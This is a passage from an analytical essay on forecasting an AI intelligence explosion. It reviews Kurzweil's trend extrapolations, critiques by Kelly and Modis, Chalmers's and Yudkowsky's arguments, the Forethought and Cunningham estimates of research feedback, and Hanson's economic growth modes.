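To get from this curve to a date for machine intelligence, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Biologists can estimate the number of neurons and connections, but Kurzweil assumed that one signal at one connection amounts to one calculation, and that nothing else in the brain matters much. In the 2005 appendix, he used 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and about 10^19 for one that simulates the important details of every neuron and connection.

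The formula reaches 10^16 in about 2023 and 10^19 some eight and a half years later, so even a thousandfold error about the brain would not delay the date by much. Kurzweil is right that his method tolerates such large errors, but only because the curve is so steep. If computing per dollar took two years to double, the same error would delay the date by twenty years. He also assumed that computers after 2000 would mostly do the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his own reckoning, this saving brings the date forward by about six years.

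Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would need software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected personal computers to be powerful enough by about 2020 and researchers to have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, so he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. A machine passes this test if judges who exchange typed messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which.

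The date of 2029 therefore depends on a hardware forecast that extends a century of measurements and a much weaker software forecast, which relies on improvements in scanners and on Kurzweil's expectation that understanding will keep up with the data. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. His argument therefore leaves open whether the software would be ready in time. Kurzweil had already predicted 2029 in a 1999 book, six years before he published this version of the argument.

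### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

A machine that passes the Turing test would not yet amount to the Singularity, which Kurzweil defines as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. To date it, he compares the computing power that the world produces in a year with the power of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26. AI Impacts reconstructs the rest of the calculation from his book:

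| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing per year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New computing power per year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

When Kurzweil wrote, the world was spending more than $10^11 a year on computation, and he assumed this would reach $10^12 by 2030. The other figures for both periods are extrapolations. With spending held at that level, the whole billionfold increase comes from cheaper computing. That would take about 30 doublings in about fourteen years, or roughly one every six months. His own formula is slower, reaching 10^26 for $1,000 only in about 2049.

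The arithmetic gives no reason to single out the mid-2040s. By these figures, the world would build as much computing power each year in the early 2030s as all human brains have. Kurzweil doesn't call this the Singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough, and he sets the date at the point when the ratio reaches a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold ratio would cause a profound disruption when parity would not. It says the number might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

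The date therefore comes from Kurzweil's choice of threshold, but it is not completely arbitrary. Parity would put the Singularity in the early 2030s, and on Kurzweil's formula, raising his threshold from a billion to a trillion would delay it by only about six years. The range is narrow because Kurzweil projects such rapid improvement in computing, which is also why errors about the brain matter so little. Slower improvement would widen it.

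Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates will stay finite. He says the change will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their minds, while those who have merged with machines will keep up. On this account, 2045 is the date of a break only for some observers.

The forecast also covers the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045, when machines as capable as people would be designing their successors. Good and Yudkowsky expect this feedback loop to outpace the old trend. Kurzweil expects the loop too, but thinks it will keep the trend going. He uses it to answer the objection that progress must slow once it becomes too fast for human engineers to follow.

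### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law and both dates. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had once expected human-level AI in the 2040s or 2050s, but by May 2022 had come to agree with him on 2029. At one point they expected it as early as 2026, which he joked put him among the people who expected slow progress.

His account of how the software would be built had changed more than his date. In 2001 he called copying the brain the most compelling way to get human-level software, though he also mentioned training large neural networks. In 2024 his leading examples were language models such as GPT-4, which learn from text rather than copying a scanned brain. He had justified 2029 partly by the progress of brain scanning, which did little to produce the systems he now cites. The change could still be taken as support for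 his method, which is meant to work even when no one knows how the software will be built.

Kurzweil also reports slower growth in hardware than his old formula implies. He writes that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The formula implies a doubling time of eleven months by 2023 and an increase of about 220,000 times since 2005, roughly twenty times what he reports. He now presents the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, without the upward curve, which means ordinary exponential growth.

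This matters much more for 2045 than for 2029. At sixteen months per doubling, the billionfold improvement projected between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take forty years, though higher spending could make up part of the difference. Kurzweil has also kept the 2045 date while changing the measure behind it. He originally based it on a year's production of computing power, but now says that by 2045 people will have connected their brains to computers and extended their minds "many millions-fold".

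### The milestone chart

Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He makes this claim even though general progress has no unit of measurement, unlike computing speed, which can be measured in calculations per second. To support it, he needs evidence from outside computing, and part of that evidence comes from "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in his 2005 book.

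The chart covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the number of years since each event, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event, the appearance of complex cells, came two billion years later. The personal computer was about thirty years old when Kurzweil wrote, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after it. In both cases the gap is about half the event's age, and most of the other points lie close to the straight line between these two.

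Kurzweil chose the events himself and anticipated the complaint that he had chosen them to fit the trend. He therefore plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more widely but followed the same trend. He then added a chart by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events on thirteen such lists into 28 "canonical milestones". It showed the same acceleration with less scatter.

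Using fifteen lists answers the charge that the pattern reflects one man's taste, but it does not rule out a bias that all the compilers share. People know much more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and they divide recent history more finely. Kurzweil, for example, gives all of agriculture a single point, but gives the computer and the personal computer one each. The lists are also not fully independent, since Modis compiled two of them.

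The axes make the trend look stronger than it is. If an event happened a hundred years ago and its successor has already happened, the gap between them must be less than a hundred years. Recent events on the chart therefore always have short gaps after them, no matter who chooses them.

The straight line also conflicts with Kurzweil's own law. If each gap is half the time remaining until some date, the gaps keep halving, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth with b = 1. The pattern breaks down at the present, the date from which the chart counts backwards. Kurzweil did not believe that progress would become infinite in 2005, and he did not use the chart to calculate the 2045 date.

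### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. The line on the chart stops about thirty years before the present. Kelly describes how another blogger, Kevin Drum, extended the line to the present and found that the Singularity seemed to be happening now. Kelly argues that the chart would have given the same result at almost any time, and that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

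Franklin could not have done this with Kurzweil's events, which include very little from the decades before 1800. He would have had to add events from his own lifetime that Kurzweil leaves out, and he probably would have, because they would have seemed important to him. Kelly's example therefore works best as an illustration of the bias towards recent history.

Kelly also objects that an exponential curve on ordinary axes looks almost vertical at its right-hand end, wherever that end is. He reproduces graphs by Philip Winston in which a curve appears to shoot upwards in thirty years' time. When Winston extends the curve by ten years and redraws it to fit, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks vertical at its new end. Kelly concludes that a singularity of this type is a mirage that moves with the observer.

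An exponential curve has no point where it starts to steepen sharply, so a writer in any decade can place that point in their own time. Kurzweil's books give some support to this. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s.

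The objection does not affect Kurzweil's calculation of 2045, because redrawing a graph does not change the year in which $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. Kelly also expects a profound change, but he thinks people will recognise it only afterwards, just as nobody noticed the moment when humans began to talk.

### Modis's objections

Modis had worked on the acceleration of history before Kurzweil's book appeared, and he did not welcome Kurzweil's conclusions. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) writes that he once believed he had discovered the subject, and that he kept his distance when he found it had gained a following. He calls Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the Singularity but says it lacks scientific rigour. He complains that Kurzweil and his allies do not define their terms precisely, check their data meticulously or estimate their uncertainties.

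The complaint about uncertainty applies to the milestones too. Kurzweil says that grouping the events removes noise from the lists. Modis notes that the milestone dates are generally averages over clusters of events. Averaging makes the line tidier but hides how far the sources disagree, which matters most for recent milestones, where the gaps between them are short.

Modis fitted an S-curve to his own milestones, and according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, the fit puts the peak rate of change at around 1990. But Kurzweil uses the same milestones as evidence that change is still accelerating. Only four of the events on his version of the chart come from the last six centuries, and the most recent is a cluster that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA. Four points are too few to show whether change has peaked.

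In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that grows exponentially turns out to follow an S-curve. He takes Kurzweil's knee to be roughly the moment when an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential. A standard S-curve is about 10% below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, so only about a tenfold increase remains. As evidence that a slowdown has begun, he reports that American output is no longer growing exponentially. Kurzweil had claimed in 2005 that recessions, and even the Great Depression, were minor cycles after which the economy returned to its exponential path.

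The tenfold limit has already failed for computing. Kurzweil placed the knee at about 2005, and by his figures the amount of computing a dollar buys has since grown 11,200-fold. The limit may still hold for economic output or the pace of major milestones, which are closer to what most people mean by progress. Cheaper computing does not guarantee that either will speed up.

Modis could answer Kurzweil's point about successive techniques by saying that a series of S-curves may itself level off. Kurzweil accepts that this will happen eventually, because matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he doesn't expect the limit to matter for a couple of centuries. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is, and the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether the limit is high or low.

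## The view that the mechanism can be modelled without a precedent

Kurzweil and Modis could draw opposite conclusions from similar growth curves because the curves do not show what causes the growth. A third group of writers starts from the causes, asking how much each gain in machine intelligence contributes to the next and whether the process can sustain itself. If they could answer these questions, they would not need a historical precedent.

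Physicists have made at least one successful forecast by modelling a mechanism without a precedent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that a self-sustaining chain reaction would become possible between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. The team therefore held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods and then drew one out a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Anyone extrapolating from these pulls would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

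On average, each neutron in Fermi's pile led to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were emitted late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood neutrons and uranium, and he could not have learned it from the earlier counts. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well. He hoped to learn whether the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, just strong enough or far stronger, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the date.

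### Chalmers's premises

Good went from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion in a single sentence, and called the result unquestionable. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an article he published in 2010, restated the argument as three premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected:

1. Before long, there will be AI, meaning machines at the human level.
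2. Soon after that, there will be AI+, machines above the human level.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, machines as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors could stop them.

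Chalmers supported the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so engineers might be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution may produce intelligence on very few planets. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on one of those planets, so the human case cannot show how easy it is. Chalmers accepted that this was a serious worry and gave more weight to copying the brain. He thought researchers could simulate cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, and he allowed a second century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

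The second premise requires only a method of building AI that people can improve a little. The third depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each machine might improve on its designer by less than the one before. If the first machine gains ten points, the second gains five, and each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case because they require each generation to beat the last by at least some fixed amount. That meets the formal objection, but a definition can't establish whether real machines could keep improving by that amount.

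The argument also establishes little about speed. Hanson, another commentator, found its conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between mice and people. But Chalmers's own premises allow decades for each stage, so someone could accept them all without expecting anything like an explosion.

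### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky treated Good's feedback loop as a question about investment. He asked how much intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve its hardware or algorithms, and he described three possibilities.

The process stalls if returns are poor. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so suppose that w units of mental work bring a gain of log₂ w. Then 1,000 units bring a gain of 9.97. If the machine adds that gain to its original 1,000 units and tries again, the gain is 9.98, and further rounds hardly change it.

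With middling returns, AI would behave like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested what they produced. Growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, who expected that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

If the returns are large, the first machine to achieve them quickly gains a lead by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky defended this possibility with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".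 Even a careful version would only show how hard brains were to improve by natural selection, and engineers may find different things easy or hard.

All three cases draw on the past, despite the ambition to do without a precedent. Yudkowsky wanted to use the past to test models, rather than to find an event that resembled the transition. Each side would write down a formula for the returns it expected and say which historical observations would contradict it. A formula that implied human evolution was impossible, for instance, would be rejected.

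### The objection that improvements get harder

A programmer tuning a slow program may halve its running time in the first afternoon, then save only a few per cent over the following month. Hanson thought in 1998 that self-improving machines would also face diminishing returns, and the philosopher David Thorstad makes this problem central to *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

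In those industries, however, success did not produce more researchers. A better tractor does not help design the next one. Yudkowsky makes a related point about agriculture, science and computers, none of which allowed people to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. The record of diminishing returns comes from a time when researchers' minds stayed much the same. This reply weakens the record as evidence against an explosion, but it includes no estimate of how large the returns would be once those minds could change.

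*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also explains that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each further improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel or shared results save them from repeating what others have done. Its test for recursive self-improvement requires more than this acceleration. Each system has to help build a successor that needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and these gains have to continue across a series of systems.

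### Counting the doublings

In a March 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced the dispute to a question about one number, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research on software doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in time:

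2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Time needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.19 times | the same | 0.89 times |
| Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Improvements get harder in every column of the table. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before, but the machines have become 100% more productive, so it arrives sooner. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic therefore has to show that improvements get harder faster than the researchers multiply, which in this model means that r is below 1. (In the growth equation, b equals 1 − 1/r, so it is positive whenever r is above 1.)

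With r fixed at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four years and seven months. Progress must reach some limit first, and the size of the explosion depends on how far away that limit is. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They counted years of progress at recent rates, which include the effect of more computing power, although software alone would drive the explosion.

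Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in these specific percentages. They estimated the limits of software by interviewing people about how far efficiency might improve and asking others to review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two accepted that it was fair to call the resulting range much too narrow, and that a wider one would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

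### Estimating r

Nobody has watched AI systems do all of their own research, so estimates of r come from years when people did most of it. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, in line with the growth of laboratories' staff and of computing power for experiments. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing needed to train a model to a given level, so efficiency doubles when that amount halves.

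The estimates of algorithmic progress that they collect differ widely. If effort triples each year, these estimates imply the following values:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
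| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 | the same |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.10 | 0.70 times |

The range includes both a quick fizzle and a rapid explosion. Cunningham and colleagues choose the middle row, which puts r exactly on the boundary. The estimates differ partly because the last two rows include improvements made after a model's initial training. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is large enough to matter, total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress would imply a lower r.

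Another difficulty is that the difference between small and large models suggests many recent algorithms help only when developers train very large models. Past progress in software may therefore have depended on growing computing power, whereas the example assumes a fixed number of chips. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping altogether until the computing power used for training catches up. But they also give a more favourable explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for other algorithms and found them.

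### Bottlenecks

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method still has to train a model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other work. If the stock of chips stays fixed, ten times as many researchers would have to share the same capacity for experiments. It is unclear whether good ideas can replace experiments. Two members of the same team tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive.

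Uneven progress can also stall the loop. Suppose that building a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total computing needed from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no improvement can bring it below 50. Progress would look explosive for a while and then almost stop unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

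Their list of other possible bottlenecks includes high-quality data, computing power to run the AI researchers, and human judgement about which problems deserve attention. Philip Trammell, a co-author, added another in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He argued that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research. For example, a thousand researchers cannot finish a month-long experiment in under an hour.

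More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This second loop could ease some of these bottlenecks and could in principle sustain acceleration by itself. It is slower than the software loop because chips and power supplies take time to build, and local residents can object to new data centres. In the software argument, an explosion requires none of this expansion, but that version is also the most vulnerable to these bottlenecks.

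### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration in AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to full automation.

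Their condition for acceleration is that r, multiplied by the response of research effort to better algorithms, exceeds 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the response is 1 and r only has to exceed 1. In a real laboratory, better algorithms have to produce a more capable model, and that model has to get more research done. The team measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort also has to double to keep the loop going, so each point has to raise it by roughly 15%.

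To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, the team compared two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in April 2026, staff reported getting about four times as much done with Claude's help. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

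On these figures, the feedback already matters. If AI gave no help and all outside inputs stayed fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take twice as long as the last. With a gain of 9% a point, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last. Algorithms have kept improving at a steady pace because the laboratories have also added people and chips.

The estimate of 9% is probably too high. It relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the cost, as one estimate for training models suggests, making it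 four times as productive might raise total research effort by only about 60%.

Other uncertainties suggest that the loop may be closer to sustaining itself. The 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones. If the whole gain had come during the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, and research effort had only tripled, about 7% a point would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Based on their figures, the loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself so far, but it is hard to tell how far away the threshold is.

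Direct observations of AI in research give a mixed picture. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its employees wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from the same document. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. Much of the code may add little to research. The second figure is closer to measuring the judgement that sceptics say machines lack, but it covers single decisions rather than whole projects. In other tests, recent models generally beat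 people who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that helps optimise an algorithm with a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that AI agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent can make impressive progress in its first week and very little in its second, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the first week will greatly overestimate later progress.

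METR looked for this effect in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR concluded that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an entry from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily. Improving such an entry is hard, but a self-improving system would always start from the best software yet produced.

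### What the models take for granted

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the most important link, how much extra research comes from a more capable model. Studies of AI at work usually compare people who have a model with people who have none, but a forecaster needs to know how much more research a laboratory gets done when it replaces one model with a slightly better one. The 9% figure is a stand-in for that measurement.

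The models also assume that r will stay about the same when machines replace people, or will change in a way the forecaster can guess. Estimates of r come from human researchers working with growing numbers of chips. Machines might run out of good ideas sooner because they resemble one another, or they might find ideas that people would have missed. Forecasters cannot learn which is more likely from averages over the human period. The trend forecasters face a similar problem, but those who use a causal model at least know which number might change.

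Forecasters make a larger assumption when they turn software efficiency into intelligence. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in efficiency might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. The extra copies and speed can be calculated once someone decides how to divide the gain. The improvement in ability is a guess about how much better a mind becomes with more computing, and it is the part that would take the machines from Vinge's weak superhumanity towards the strong kind.

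Sceptics who rely on bottlenecks also assume that an AI system will not find ways round them. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas a capable agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way round it. A system short of chips might learn to get more from each experiment. One short of data might discover, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a learning method that needs much less. Current evidence does not show how often such workarounds exist.

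Laboratories could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing to see which one limits progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

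## The view that history does hold precedents

Writers who model the mechanism still take their numbers from the past. A fourth group goes further and claims that something like the transition has already happened, so forecasters can take the outside view. They disagree about which past events to use. Some compare the transition with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which made economic growth more than a hundred times faster, and conclude that the next change could be enormous. Others compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades.

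### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubted much of Vinge's account, but he still expected great change. In the year of their exchange he wrote *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000. The paper is about world product, the total value of everything people produce. Nobody measured this before recent centuries, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population. He could do this because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so production was roughly proportional to population.

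Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the present. He then fitted a curve that combines several exponentials, which he calls growth modes. Within a mode, output doubles at regular intervals. In the growth equation, b is zero in every mode, and k jumps when a new mode takes over.

| | Animal brains | Hunting | Farming | Industry |
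|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 34 million years | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years |
| Speed compared with the previous mode | – | 152 times | 246 times | 144 times |
| Doublings so far, or before the next mode took over | about 16 | 8.9 | 7.6 | more than 9.2 |

The first column describes the size of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson included it because a human economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

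To forecast the next mode, he assumed that each jump in speed is a random draw from the same distribution. The three past jumps then serve as samples of the next one:

6.3 years ÷ 144 = 16 days

6.3 years ÷ 152 = 15 days

6.3 years ÷ 246 = 9 days

On this reasoning, the world economy would double every week or two. Hanson worked through a case in which it doubles every 2.3 weeks and the change begins as gradually as industrialisation did. In that case, within six years of the first noticeable effect, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

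He dated the change in a similar way, by assuming that each mode lasts about as many doublings as the others. If industry lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. If it lasted as many as brain growth, the date would be 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

In 2008 Hanson presented the argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and suggested what could make the economy grow faster. He reasoned that improving one small part of the economy can't speed up the whole. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few per cent of a rich country's output, but about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. An innovation that sped up the whole economy would therefore have to replace human labour, and he thought the most likely way to do this was to copy human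 brains in software. Factories could produce such workers far faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of making them would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.

The machines in Hanson's forecast would not have to be cleverer than people or become cleverer over time, so the forecast could still be right if Good's feedback loop turns out to be weak. It also describes life after the transition in some detail, including very high interest rates and wages too low for most people to live on. Vinge's strong claim would rule out predictions of this kind.

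### How much rests on three jumps

Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson starts. He combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of the total is then a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the parameter *a* sets how quickly the weight moves to the new one. For farming, *a* is 2.4 in the best fit, so the change is sharp. For industry, *a* is 0.094, so the change is very slow. The two modes have equal weight only in 2020, when output would double about every twelve and a half years. Output would reach the industry mode's own doubling time of 6.3 years only later, if at all. Hanson's 2008 essay describes growth from 1950 to 2003 as fairly steady, with little sign of recent acceleration.

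The essay uses rounder figures, with a current doubling time of 15 years and past jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold, and concludes that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The published range fits the earlier figure of 6.3 years better.

A larger difficulty is that Hanson found another curve that fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the first. This curve is the sum of four exponentials. It has an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and its industry mode doubles every 15 years. The extra mode splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. With these jumps among the samples, the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

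Hanson preferred the first curve, partly because the 58-year mode matches no obvious way of life and seems to be there only to smooth the transition. That is reasonable, but the data hardly favour one curve over the other, and the choice changes the slowest forecast doubling time from 16 days to four years. Even doubling every four years means growing by 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has.

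Hanson also refitted both curves using only data from before 1900. The curve with four exponentials then implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The curve he preferred implied only 22-fold growth because it dated the shift to industry forty years too late, though its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that his method was better at estimating speeds than dates. The test is less demanding than it looks, because industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so neither curve had to predict a new growth mode.

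A harder test is whether a forecaster in 1700 could have predicted the next doubling time from Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speedups gives about four to six years. The actual doubling time has been about 15 years. The forecaster would have overestimated the speed, but come much closer than anyone who expected output to keep doubling every nine centuries.

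Three jumps are still very few. If Hanson is right to treat them as independent draws from one distribution, the next jump is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so there is an even chance that it will fall outside the range of the first three. If only farming and industry count, the chance rises to two in three. The calculation also assumes that another jump will happen. Hanson acknowledged that the economy might instead be approaching limits that no faster mode could overcome.

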